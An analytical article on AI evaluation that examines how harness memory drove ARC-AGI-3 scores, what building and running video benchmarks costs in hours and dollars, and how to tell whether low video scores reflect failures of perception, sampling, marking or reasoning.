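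Tufa Labs won the competition with 72.56%. That score isn't directly comparable with the ones in the table, because competitors play different hidden games and run their systems offline on limited hardware. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry, which scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard using a single graphics processor for nine hours. The $700,000 grand prize for ARC-AGI-3 remains unclaimed.

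### What the two harnesses change

A language model retains nothing between requests, so software must resend any earlier information it needs. The standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to write. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes GPT-5.6 Sol's low score in July to two features of the official software. 凤凰网's *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026), a Chinese news report on the post, gives the details.

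The software discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and short notes, but not the plan behind them, so it had to work out the game again at each turn. The software also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. If each screen takes 4,096 characters, at most 42 screens fit. People take about 50 actions to complete one level of a public game, so a model could reach the end of a level without being able to see how it began.

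OpenAI's harness kept the reasoning between moves and used compaction, which replaces a long history with a shorter version instead of cutting off the beginning. In OpenAI's own runs, these two changes raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3%, with the model producing a sixth as much output. (The 13.3% is higher than the official 7.8%, probably because OpenAI used the easier public games.) The provider adapter for GPT-6 Astra makes the same two changes.

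ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before answering. The score with no reasoning effort comes from Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
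| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| None | – | 96.7% |

Going from medium to maximum effort adds 24 points with the standard harness but almost nothing with the adapter. This fits OpenAI's explanation, since a model that has to work out the game again at every move needs to think hard each time, while one that remembers its conclusions can mostly apply them.

The 96.7% in the bottom row is harder to explain. If the setting really turns private reasoning off, the adapter has little reasoning to keep, so the score must come mainly from a better record of the game. We can't confirm this from ARC Prize's figures, because the adapter changes both features at once.

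### Does memory belong to the model or to the test?

In March, the Foundation held that official scores should involve no harness. It gave every model the same short prompt and no tools, because it wanted to measure the model's intelligence and not the ingenuity of people who build software around it. It also argued that a truly general AI wouldn't need outside help designed for a particular task.

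The Foundation supported this with tests of a harness from Duke University that lets a model search its own history by running Python code. The harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game, but on another the model scored 0% with or without it. The Foundation concluded that gains from purpose-built harnesses don't carry over to unfamiliar games. But the Duke team had built the harness around three other games and had no access to either of these two at the time. The harness therefore did help on one unfamiliar game, and the example shows only that the gains are uneven.

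The name "no harness" was also misleading, because the official software still determined what the model remembered. It kept past moves and short notes but not the private reasoning behind them, while people in the Foundation's testing centre kept all their thoughts from one move to the next. This put models at a disadvantage in the comparison, since a person with only their moves and notes to look back on would probably have needed more actions.

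Constantin argues that the 99.9% in the September result came from OpenAI's harness, not the model. She notes that Astra with no reasoning effort in the adapter scores 34 points higher than Astra at maximum effort in the standard harness. That is good evidence that memory matters a great deal, but her claim is too strong. Nothing in ARC Prize's description of the adapter suggests that it contains any knowledge of the games. The same two changes raised GPT-5.6 Sol to only 38.3%, probably on easier games, so most of the gap between 38.3% and 99.9% must come from the model.

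A reasonable dividing line is whether the software was made for the test. A memory feature that a company offers with its model for every kind of task is part of what its customers use, while a list of tips for grid games is not. The Foundation comes close to this view in its own paper, where it predicts that the best general ideas from outside harnesses will end up in companies' products, as happened with step-by-step reasoning, which began as a prompting method and was later built into models.

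The standard harness is still useful because it puts every model under the same restriction. Adapters differ from company to company, so comparing two adapter scores partly compares memory software. But the standard harness favours models that are good at writing notes to themselves, so it doesn't isolate reasoning either. Publishing both scores, as ARC Prize now does, is more informative than choosing one.

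Competition entries go further than the adapter by adding tools as well as memory. Frieder's system has the model save confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts in files, which remain available when the conversation gets too long. Tufa Labs' June entry dropped its oldest messages, much as the official software did, but kept the state of the game in a running Python program. Tufa Labs also found that the model did worse with hand-made tools and better when it improvised its own.

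### Early predictions and the outcome

Before and at the launch, many people took the low scores to mean that current methods lacked something basic. The Foundation wrote in *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), its report on the previous year's competition, that the new format "requires new AI capabilities to succeed", including exploration, planning and memory. It headed its preview page "New ideas still needed." A March survey, *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), concluded from the preview results that even systems good at static reasoning could not learn on their own. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) described a gap between AI that follows instructions and AI that can explore and adapt.

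A little over five months after the launch, GPT-6 Astra had nearly closed that gap on this benchmark. Better memory software can't account for all the progress, because scores with the standard harness also rose, from 0.5% in March to 81.2% in December. The predictions were right that models would need to explore, plan and remember, but they greatly overestimated how long that would take. Frieder's entry is an openly available language model that can write to files and has no separately trained method of exploring, so the progress didn't require an obviously different kind of system.

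The March scores were also low partly because the software discarded what the model had learned, which looked like an inability to learn. That can't be the whole explanation, though, since Opus 4.6 failed one game completely even with a harness that let it search its history.

Practice on similar games could be another reason for the rise. Keeping the test games hidden prevents a model from memorising their solutions, but a company could still generate thousands of its own grid games and train on them. The Foundation's paper warns about this and calls it domain-specific overfitting. The scores alone don't show how much of it happened. ARC Prize observed that Astra turned unfamiliar games into logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking them. This looks like real learning during play, whether or not practice taught the model to do it.

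### What acting adds, and what it mixes in

An interactive test can show whether a player is learning, which a single answer can't. If a player wastes 30 moves on the first level and almost none on the next three, it has probably worked out the rules and carried them forward. If it wastes 30 on every level, it may be getting through by trial and error. Scoring each level separately shows this difference, and the human baseline provides a reference for judging its size.

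In interactive environments, however, the cause of a wrong move is less clear. A short-video question usually gives the model everything it needs in one input. A model that makes a wrong move at move 60 of a game may have misunderstood a rule, or it may have discovered the rule at move 5 and lost it when the software cut the history. The software's effect is large enough to change comparisons between models. In the December results, GPT-6.2 Astra leads Gemini 4 Argon by 20.5 points with the standard harness and by 2.5 with adapters, although the gap narrows partly because scores can't go above 100%.

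Readers can easily miss the effect of the harness when a score is reported without it. Constantin points out that in September many reports compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, though Astra's score came from the adapter and Sol's from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness.

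## What does it cost to build and run these tests?

Benchmark builders have to find or make the videos, write and check the questions, and measure how well people answer them. If they keep part of the test secret, they also have to run it themselves or trust a few partners with it. Most of this work happens once, but testing each new model costs more money, and someone has to build a replacement once the best models have solved the test. Benchmark papers tend to report only some of these costs, so their totals are hard to compare.

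### Paying for rejected questions

Many questions fail the checks, and the builders pay for those too:

cost per usable item = cost per candidate / share of candidates that survive checking

If writing and checking a question costs $20, each usable question costs $40 when half are kept and $100 when one in five is kept.

In practice, quality checks can eliminate most of the questions written for a test. For *ViTexQA* (2026), a set of questions about text that appears in videos, eight people wrote questions about real footage and four others evaluated them. One round of quality scoring cut 20,867 question-answer pairs to 6,902, or 33%. If each pair took ten minutes to write, that is about 30 minutes of writing for each pair kept.

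The survival rate also depends on what the test is for. Only 34.8% of the questions in DementiaCare-Bench needed the frames in order, so each usable question cost nearly three times as much for a test of order as for a general video test.

Checking questions also costs money, and running the cheaper checks first lowers the total. Suppose a $1 check and a $10 check each reject half the questions they are applied to. For 100 candidate questions, running the $1 check first costs 100 × $1 + 50 × $10 = $600. Running the $10 check first costs $1,050 and leaves the same 25 questions.

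### The Video Thinking Test

Zhang, Chew and colleagues (2025) report their working hours in unusual detail in *Towards Video Thinking Test*. Their benchmark has 1,000 YouTube videos, all shorter than 65 seconds. Each video has a main question and four variants: a rewording, a version with a correct hint, a version with a misleading hint, and a multiple-choice version. If the main question is which player's head a man tapped and the answer is number 8, the misleading version asks whether he tapped number 9.

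Each main question had to be hard enough that at least one of three AI models got it wrong at least once in three attempts. It also had to be answerable from 80 evenly spaced frames, so that missing frames couldn't explain a wrong answer. Two more people checked the work at most stages. The table groups the hours by type of work.

| Work | Items | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Trial run | 226 | 169.5 |
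| Finding and checking videos | 2,977 | 793.9 |
| Writing main questions, answers and explanations | 2,338 | 1,169.0 |
| Checking them | 2,338 | 1,402.8 |
| Checking that 80 frames are enough | 1,344 | 672.0 |
| Writing the variants | 5,200 | 832.0 |
| Checking the variants | 5,200 | 832.0 |
| Measuring people | 6,500 | 1,040.0 |
| Sum | | 6,911.2 |

Zhang and colleagues report a total of 8,227 hours, 1,316 more than the rows in their table add up to. The supplement to the conference version of *Towards Video Thinking Test* has the same rows and total. Either the table leaves out some work or the total is wrong.

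The stated total works out to 8.2 hours per published video, or 99 minutes per question. The sum of the rows works out to 6.9 hours per video, or 83 minutes per question. Counting the 300 additional videos that the team kept for other uses lowers the row-based figures to 5.3 hours and 64 minutes. Hours per video is the better measure because all five questions about a video are about the same fact.

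Checking the questions took 2,907 hours, about 45% more than writing them. A main question took half an hour to write, and two people then spent 18 minutes each checking it, so a candidate cost 1.1 hours. Of the 2,338 candidates, 1,344 survived (57%), so each survivor cost

1.1 / 0.575 ≈ 1.9 hours.

The team wrote variants only for the 1,300 videos that had also passed the frame check. Writing and checking variants for all 2,338 would have taken about 1,330 more hours.

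None of these checks tested whether answering a question requires seeing the frames in order. Some questions surely do require it, such as one about how many times someone folds a lotus stem, but the time spent per question that tests temporal reasoning must be more than 83 minutes, by an unknown amount.

### Six minutes per instance

The much smaller figure for *TimeBlind* covers only the review. Reviewers spent 62.2 hours, or about 6 minutes for each of the 600 instances they kept. This leaves out the time spent drafting questions, searching the internet for clips, building scenes in Unity and running the human baseline, as well as the time of the ten people who recorded more than half of the videos. If each pair took half an hour, finding or recording about 300 distinct pairs of videos would have taken 150 hours, more than twice as long as the review.

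Even the checking alone took much less time for TimeBlind. Its reviewers spent about 3 minutes per question, compared with about 27 for the Video Thinking Test. TimeBlind's questions have two possible answers and its clips are very short, so reviewers have less to disagree about. Reviewers of the Video Thinking Test had to agree on open-ended answers and on written explanations of them.

The review time also gives a rough idea of how many instances failed. Two people reviewed each instance, taking two to three minutes each. At that speed, 62.2 hours is enough for between 620 and 930 instances, so between 4% and 36% of them failed.

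Longer videos make every check take longer. *Video-MME-v2* (2026) has 800 videos that average 10.4 minutes, with four questions each. It took 12 annotators and 50 reviewers 3,300 hours, which is about 4.1 hours per video, or about an hour per question. The questions went through up to five rounds of quality control. Watching a video five times takes 52 minutes at that average length and five hours if the video is an hour long.

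### Making 135 games

Each game in ARC-AGI-3 needs its own rules, levels and code, so the ARC Prize Foundation set up a game studio and hired eleven developers. They started in Unity, a commercial game engine, but found it too slow to work with for such simple games, so they wrote their own engine in Python. The Foundation's president, Gregory Kamradt, describes the work in Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*.

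A game went through four stages:

1. The developer wrote a half-page description, and the rest of the team criticised it.
2. The developer built a prototype and colleagues played it.
3. People who had never seen the game tried to beat it. If they couldn't, it went back to the developer.
4. The finished game went into one of the public or hidden sets.

According to *ARC-AGI-3*, developers worked fastest with three or four games in progress at once, and thinking of a new game was often harder than programming it. Kamradt says running the studio took much more work than he had expected. The Foundation had to interview developers, change how it paid them halfway through, test their games and dismiss the developers who didn't work out.

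As part of the checking, a program played each game at random for up to a million steps to make sure that luck alone would not beat any level after the first. The team wanted an engine that could run at 1,000 frames per second. At that speed, with one frame per step, a million steps would take about 17 minutes.

Human testers were more expensive. The Foundation paid each one $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every game solved. In all, 486 people made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. If each person came once, the fees totalled $56,000 to $68,000 and the bonuses at most $14,500, or roughly $135 to $200 per candidate. Only 135 of the candidates are in the final sets, so testing cost about $400 to $600 per game in use, or less if some of the others are in reserve. These figures exclude the testing centre and its staff.

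The developers' time almost certainly cost far more. *ARC Prize 2025*, published in January 2026, describes ARC-AGI-3 as the team's focus for the previous six months, and the benchmark came out that March. If all eleven developers had worked full time for those eight months, each of the 135 games would have taken about 14 working days. The real figure could be much lower, since some developers left and others probably joined late, but the testers' recorded playing time was only about three hours per game.

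Keeping games secret also adds to the cost. The Foundation hides 110 of the 135 games, so it had to build more than five for every one the public can play. ARC-AGI-2, by contrast, had about ten public tasks for every private one.

### The bill for running a model

Running a static test is fairly cheap. At the default Gemini settings, asking all 3,200 questions in Video-MME-v2 separately would take about 140 million tokens. At an assumed price of $2 per million, that is about $280, not counting the model's answers. A frame-shuffling test would cost another $280, and a blind test would cost almost nothing.

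In an interactive test, the model has to read the screen and reason again after every move. ARC Prize spent $26,098 on GPT-6 Astra's best run with the standard harness, or about $475 for each of the 55 games. The table shows the cost at four levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | $37,317 | $18,147 |
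| High | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | $48,090 | $19,285 |

Testing Astra at maximum effort cost just over half as much as at medium effort, and the score was higher. At maximum effort, Astra reasons more before each move but needs far fewer moves. The adapter cut the cost further, and the Foundation's limit on actions per level also keeps it down.

These eight runs cost about $226,000, roughly three to four times what the Foundation appears to have paid all its human testers. Testing another model means paying for new runs, but not paying the testers again.

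Costs vary just as much between models. *VibeVideoBench* (2026) tests AI agents that make videos by writing code. Testing nine systems on 239 tasks cost about $12,800, and the average cost per task ranged from $0.32 for GLM-5.3-Flash to $15.38 for Claude Opus 5.5. GPT-6 Astra, at $8.19 per task, scored slightly higher than Opus. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, at $0.47, scored about 5% lower than Astra.

High running costs can make results less precise by limiting how many instances are tested. TimeBlind tested longer reasoning on only 30% of its instances to save on computing. Going from 600 instances to 180 widens the margin of error on a score near 50% from about ±4 points to about ±7.

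### Cheaper ways to get questions

Filtering existing benchmarks requires no new videos or questions. The Video-Oasis audit used up to 18 model answers per question and kept 46% of the questions, which works out to up to about 39 answers for each question kept. Small open models can generate these answers cheaply. But if the existing benchmarks contain few questions with long chains of dependent steps, filtering won't produce more.

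Test builders can also pair old videos with new questions. *SVUBench* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a test of live video, uses footage from four existing datasets. AI models sorted the videos and drafted many of the annotations, and people then checked the results. The test has 12,131 questions, nearly four times as many as Video-MME-v2.

The drawback of reusing public datasets is leakage. Zhang and colleagues object that many models may have trained on the 11 datasets that MVBench draws on. Video-MME-v2 favours recent videos, with more than 80% dating from 2025 or later and nearly 40% from after October 2025. It also excludes well-known films and television programmes. Using recent videos protects the test only from models whose training data ends before the videos appeared, so the protection weakens with each new generation of models.

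Once someone has written a program that generates videos, making more takes almost no human work. *A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* (2026) describes a set of tasks for models that generate video. An automated system produced a million training examples, 10,000 from each of 100 task designs. But people still had to design the tasks. More than 50 contributed, and the organisers approved 150 of over 500 proposed designs. Each of the 100 tasks in the test also needs its own scoring rule.

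The programs also need maintenance. A successor, *VBVR-Pro* (2026), has 300 generators, half of which are revised versions of the original 150. The team reviewed all 300 by inspecting samples and checking the code that solves each task.

This approach gives up natural video. The first suite uses abstract scenes to keep camera movement and memorised footage from affecting the scores. But as with Video-MME-Logical, a good score on such scenes is weak evidence of how a model would perform on real footage. Also, a million examples generated from 100 designs test only 100 kinds of problem.

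AI models can also write and check the questions. *PlaylistEval* (Islam and Song, 2026) used this method to build a test for AI judges, which must choose the better of two answers about a 100-hour collection of videos. One model writes a question, a correct answer and four wrong ones, and models from other companies look for faults. Free rule-based checks and cheap text-only checks come first, and only questions that pass go to models that process the video. When a question fails, the model that wrote it gets the reason and tries again.

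Building the whole benchmark cost $352, or about $1 per accepted question, including failed attempts. To check the answers, Islam and Song had people judge 152 of the 630 answer pairs. The judges agreed with the intended choice 93% of the time. If that agreement rate holds for all 630 pairs, people would disagree with the intended choice on about 44 of them. At $4.70 per pair, the check cost about $714, twice as much as building the benchmark.

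Automatic checking also limits how hard the questions can be. Islam and Song keep a set of answers only if a model given the relevant parts of the video can rank the wrong ones correctly. This removes errors, but it also removes answer sets that depend on details the model can't detect. The loss may be small for their test, because its difficulty is supposed to come from searching 100 hours of video, which the checking model doesn't have to do. It would matter more in a test like TimeBlind, where the difficulty lies in seeing what happens in a short clip. A checking model that can't tell a gentle push from a forceful one would reject questions about that difference, even though the test needs them.

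Human review can keep such questions, but it brings back much of the cost. *CineMME* (2026), a test about dialogue and stories in film, also started from machine-made candidates. One person corrected each candidate and a second checked the result. Annotation and review still took experts about 1,600 hours for 975 clips, or about 1.6 hours per clip. Lyu and colleagues concentrated their review on tasks where an AI model disagreed with the answer key. This saves effort but gives less attention to mistakes that the model and the key share.

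### How long does a benchmark last?

ARC-AGI-3 took longer to build than it took to solve. When ARC Prize launched it on 25 March 2026, no leading model scored above 1%. On 3 September, 162 days later, ARC Prize reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter.

The test's builders had expected it to last longer. Lukas Donkers, the first game developer the Foundation hired, told Push to Talk that only a system from "a completely new paradigm" would solve it, though he was speaking only for himself.

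The earlier tests in the series lasted longer. ARC-AGI-1 came out in 2019, and leading models didn't pass 90% until 2025. ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025, and the best models were approaching 90% about a year later. The most expensive format therefore lasted the shortest time. But models were also improving faster by 2026, so this doesn't show that interactive tests become outdated sooner than static ones.

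The sooner a benchmark stops being useful, the more work it takes per month of use. The 3,300 hours of work behind Video-MME-v2 come to about 138 hours per month if it separates the best models for two years, or 550 if it does so for six months. When it came out in April 2026, the best model scored 49.4 and human experts scored 90.7, which left models much less room to improve than ARC-AGI-3 did at its launch.

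A test can still be useful after the best model has solved it. With the standard harness, ARC-AGI-3 still distinguished between the leading models in December 2026, and it can measure smaller and cheaper models for longer. The Foundation can also reuse its engine and four-stage process for the next set of games.

Cheap ways of building tests are most clearly useful when a test needs replacing. Islam and Song's method can run on a new collection of videos for a few hundred dollars, and a program can make longer or more complicated videos with little extra work. But new videos from the same program don't help if models have already trained on that kind of task. Scores on new questions also can't be compared with older scores unless someone reruns the older models, which might cost a few hundred dollars for a static test but tens of thousands per model for a test like ARC-AGI-3.

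Holding back part of a static test from the start avoids some of this. If the builders choose the reserve at random, it is as hard as the published part, and a model that does much better on the published questions has probably seen them or something close to them. At 5.3 hours per video, a reserve of 300 videos like those in the Video Thinking Test would take about 1,600 hours of work. ARC-AGI-3's hidden games can't be used for this check because the Foundation deliberately made them harder than the public ones.

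## Does a low score show that a model cannot reason over time?

A model can get a video question wrong for at least five reasons. The sampled frames may miss the event, the model may misperceive the frames, or it may perceive them correctly but reason badly. It may also give the right answer in a form the scoring doesn't accept, or the answer key may be wrong. Only the third reason is clearly a failure to reason, and a score alone doesn't show how often it happens.

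A tester can separate these causes by changing one part of the test at a time:

| Possible cause | Experiment | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| The frames missed the event | Add frames that show it | The model now answers correctly |
| The model misperceived the frames | Replace them with an accurate written description | The model now answers correctly |
| The model reasoned wrongly | Use the same written description | The model still gets it wrong |
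| The scoring rejected the format | Have a person read the rejected answers | The content is right |
| The answer key is wrong | Have new people answer from the full video | They agree with each other but not with the key |

It makes sense to check the key and the format first, because a fault in either can spoil the other experiments.

A written description can also give away the answer. If the question is whether a door is opening or closing, "the door opens" answers it, while the width of the gap in each frame leaves the model to work out the direction. A tester who uses only descriptions that state the answer could mistake a failure to connect the frames for poor vision.

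### When the frames miss the event

If a hand flicks to one side for 0.4 seconds and is out of view before and after, sampling at 1 FPS catches one frame of the flick 40% of the time and never catches two. A single frame may show the hand but not which way it is moving, so a model can only guess the direction. At 5 FPS, the frames are 0.2 seconds apart, so two always fall within the flick.

In general, an event that lasts d seconds appears in f × d frames on average when the rate is f frames per second. If f × d is below 1, it is also the chance that any frame shows the event. If it is between 1 and 2, one frame always shows the event, and the chance of a second is f × d − 1. For the 0.4-second flick, this gives:

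| Frames per second | Chance that at least one frame shows it | Chance that at least two do |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 12% | 0% |
| 1 | 40% | 0% |
| 2 | 80% | 0% |
| 4 | 100% | 60% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% |

If a fifth of the questions in a two-option test were about the direction of such flicks, a perfect reasoner would score about 90% at 1 FPS, losing the other ten points only because of the sampling.

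Some short events can be inferred from sparsely sampled frames because they leave a visible change. If a door slams in 0.4 seconds, the frames before and after show it open and then shut. A swap of two identical cups can't be inferred this way because the frames before and after look the same.

Raising the frame rate directly tests whether missing frames cause low scores. On TimeBlind, going from 1 to 5 FPS added less than ten points for every model tested, so missing frames explain only part of the gap between models and people on that benchmark.

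### Did people and models see the same thing?

A gap between people and models is evidence about reasoning only if both had the same information. In *Can MLLMs Reason Beyond Language?*, ten graduate students saw only the image and the question, without internet access or other tools. But they answered questions in the fields they knew best, so their score is probably higher than a random group's would be. Few video tests match the conditions this closely. Vinoground did show people the sampled frames, and their group score fell by about five points.

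*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu et al., 2026) reports one of the largest recent gaps between people and models. Its benchmark has 288 images and 234 silent videos, each with a question about something the scene implies but doesn't state, such as why a person stops running after a bus. People and models answer in their own words, and Claude Opus 5 checks each answer against a list of required facts. Twenty people scored 93.1% overall, while the best of 25 models, GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6%.

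| | Images | Videos |
|---|---|---|
| People | 94.1% | 91.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 55.6% | 51.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 45.5% | 47.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 51.3% | 36.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 44.7% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 47.2% | 34.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra, with no image or video | 2.4% | 11.7% |

Models averaged 7.3 points lower on videos than on images, which Guo and colleagues attribute to long time spans and the difficulty of finding the key frames. But the videos and images also cover different topics. Social questions, the hardest kind for most models, make up 35% of the videos and only 10% of the images. If topic alone determined difficulty, this difference in topics would account for about 2.5 of the 7.3 points.

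The blind scores in the bottom row are probably too low, because the model was instructed not to guess if it lacked information. Many of the questions have only two plausible answers, so guesses would often have been right.

The models also received different inputs. GPT and Claude models got timestamped frames at 2 FPS, up to 500 frames. Clips longer than 250 seconds were therefore sampled at a lower rate, and in the longest, at 28 minutes, the frames were more than three seconds apart. Gemini models got the video file, which Google samples at 1 FPS by default. Meta's Muse Spark models got at most 50 frames. People answered under the same "free-form conditions" as the models, but that phrase describes how they answered. They presumably watched the clips at normal speed.

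To measure the effect of frame limits, Guo and colleagues ran four models on the videos with different maximums:

| Maximum frames | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33.8% | 30.3% | 23.1% | 18.8% |
| 50 | 41.9% | 32.1% | 27.8% | 19.7% |
| 100 | 45.3% | 32.5% | 29.1% | 28.6% |
| 200 | 47.0% | 37.2% | 26.1% | 27.4% |
| 500 | 51.7% | 36.3% | 31.2% | 27.4% |

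The paper concludes that sampling more than about 100 frames brings no large gain, but its experiment never went above 2 FPS. At that rate, a 20-second clip provides only 40 frames, so raising the frame limit from 50 to 500 changes nothing for the quarter of clips that last 20 seconds or less. The 0.4-second flick would appear in at most one frame under any of these limits. The results show the effect of sampling long videos more densely, but not whether models missed fast movements.

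### Could the marking explain the gap?

Errors in the answer key can't explain much of a 40-point gap. Three reviewers besides the author had to approve each question, and human test-takers matched the key 93.1% of the time. Even if every mismatch came from an error in the key, a perfect model could score about 93%. This assumes that the test-takers hadn't written or reviewed the questions they answered.

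The choice of judge doesn't affect scores much either. Guo and colleagues had judges from three companies mark the same five models, and no model's score varied by more than 3.6 points. But all three judges checked for the same required facts, so they could all be too strict in the same way. One question was why a woman in a video takes objects from other workers. An AI agent correctly answered that she was checking their work, but the answer failed because it didn't mention that she gave the objects back.

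### Misperception or bad reasoning?

Guo and colleagues also had Claude Opus 5 sort 8,573 wrong answers by cause. For the videos, it attributed 28% of the wrong answers to a missed cue, 22% to a misidentified person or object, and 12% to misread motion or sequence. It attributed only about 3% to reasoning, defined as drawing a wrong conclusion from correct facts.

That 3% is weak evidence that models reason well. Claude had only the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, not the video, so it couldn't check whether a missed cue was in the frames. GPT-6 Astra's answers also averaged only 40 tokens, so they contained little reasoning to inspect. Misreading a sequence of events is also a failure of temporal reasoning in the ordinary sense, even though the classification puts it in a different category.

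Replacing the video with text is a better test. *SVI-Bench* (Pan, Yi and colleagues, 2026) did this with basketball, soccer and hockey broadcasts, giving GPT-5.2 either the video or accurate descriptions of the events, drawn from the official play-by-play logs. The people whose scores appear in the table had at least five years' experience of their sport.

| Task | Best model | People | GPT-5.2 with video | GPT-5.2 with text |
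|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a question about a 10-second clip | 73.9% | 75.8% | 52.9% | – |
| Predict what happens after 3 to 15 minutes of play | 44.8% | 58.9% | 38.2% | 41.9% |
| Explain the strategy in a full game (score out of 5) | 2.17 | 4.2 | 2.06 | 2.46 |
| Search 1.8 million clips and 33,000 documents for an answer | 4.6% | – | 4.6% | 54.0% |

The text closed less than a fifth of the gap between GPT-5.2 and people on prediction and strategy. This suggests that most of the difficulty comes from something other than recognising the events. But a log of shots, passes and fouls leaves out much of what players do without the ball, so it may not show why a defence collapsed. Some of the remaining gap could still come from missing visual detail.

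The text raised the score on the search task from 4.6% to 54.0%. But text is also much easier to search than video, so the gain reflects both better perception and easier searching.

The answer also depends on the test. On VideoReasonBench, the same kind of replacement removed most of Gemini 2.5 Flash's errors, so misreading the video mattered more there.

Pan and colleagues describe a "performance cliff" from 74% on perception to 5% on search, but those two scores aren't comparable. A model with extra training scored the 74% on five-option questions, where guessing would score 20%. The search task has no options. Another of their perception tasks, finding the one clip out of 5,001 that matches a description, had a success rate of 3.0%, lower than the search score.

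### When the model chooses what to watch

In most of these tests, software picks the frames before the model receives the question. In agentic video understanding, the model processes part of the video, then chooses what else to load. Doshi and Lučić announced this feature for three of Google's Gemini Flash models on 1 September 2026, and Google's guide now also lists Gemini 3.8 Flash.

The model can choose which section of a video to load, how fast to sample it, and whether to use the pictures, the sound or a transcript. If asked how a glass broke in an hour-long video, it might search the transcript for someone's reaction, load the minute before it, and then load two seconds of that minute at a high frame rate. It can repeat this before answering.

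Doshi and Lučić say the feature cuts tokens by up to 88% and cost by up to 66%, and raises accuracy by up to 7%. The marketing news site PPC Land (2026) points out that these are best cases from different benchmarks. In the test with the 88% saving, average token use per question fell from 397,600 to 47,700, but accuracy rose only from 87.5% to 88.5%.

Guo and colleagues found larger gains in accuracy when models could use software tools to inspect the media again. They ran 388 of their tasks in two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. On the videos, Claude Fable 5.1 gained 17.9 points, Claude Opus 5 gained 15.8, GPT-5.6 Sol gained 6.8 and GPT-6 Astra gained 5.5. Many of the original errors were therefore not due to fixed limits on what the models could work out. But the agents also had more time to think, and the Claude models used 12 to 14 times as many thinking tokens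 in Claude Code as in a single attempt.

Two of the videos show errors that a second look can fix. In a 20-minute film, a man approaches a couple because the woman has dropped her handkerchief. GPT-6 Astra first said he approached because he had noticed her looking at him through opera glasses. It had 500 frames, about one every 2.4 seconds, so she could have dropped the handkerchief between frames. When run as an agent, the model made an overview of the first five minutes, enlarged a few seconds of it and found the handkerchief.

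The other video is a 30-second rugby clip, with a question about which team won. Claude Opus 5 chose the losing team at first, but when run as an agent, it corrected itself after enlarging the celebrating players. It named the right team before sampling the video faster than 2 FPS, so the extra detail probably helped more than extra frames.

A model still needs a cue to re-examine the right moment. It has none if its first pass misses the flick of a hand and nothing else in the video hints at it. Google recommends the ordinary fixed-rate mode when a task needs precision throughout a clip.

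### Do tests with fixed frames still measure the systems in use?

A benchmark score measures one way of using a model. A test at 1 FPS, for example, shows what developers get from Gemini if they keep the default settings, but not what the same model can do when it chooses its own frames. Google's own tests also used fixed frames. Its *Advancing the frontier of video understanding with Gemini 2.5* gives a limit of 256 frames for every benchmark but one.

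Other models' scores depend even more on the tester's choices. The testing company Artificial Analysis lists GPT-6 Astra as accepting text and images but not video, so a tester or an agent has to convert each video into frames. The model's video score therefore partly reflects how well the tester or agent chose those frames, much as its ARC Prize score depended on what information the harness kept available to it.

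Fixed frames are still useful for comparing models, provided each model actually receives the same ones. A system that chooses its own frames may score higher because it searches better, even if it is no better at reasoning about what it finds. Giving every model the frames that another system chose would help separate search ability from reasoning ability.

### What do the newest models score?

Humanity's Sixth Sense came out in October 2026 and doesn't include GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or any Gemini 4 model. GPT-6.2 Astra seems to have no public scores on a general video test. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 87.35% on TVBench, but its other results mostly measure other skills. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) lists four tests on which it leads, none of which uses video. For the Claude Fable series, the closest result is Fable 5.1's 36.0% on the videos in Humanity's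 Sixth Sense.

Scores on still images are easier to find. GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon both score 89% on Artificial Analysis' *MMMU-Pro Benchmark*, which uses questions about images from 30 academic subjects. But image scores are a poor guide to video scores. In Humanity's Sixth Sense, Claude Opus 5.5 beat GPT-6.1 Sol by about six points on images and trailed it by eleven on videos.
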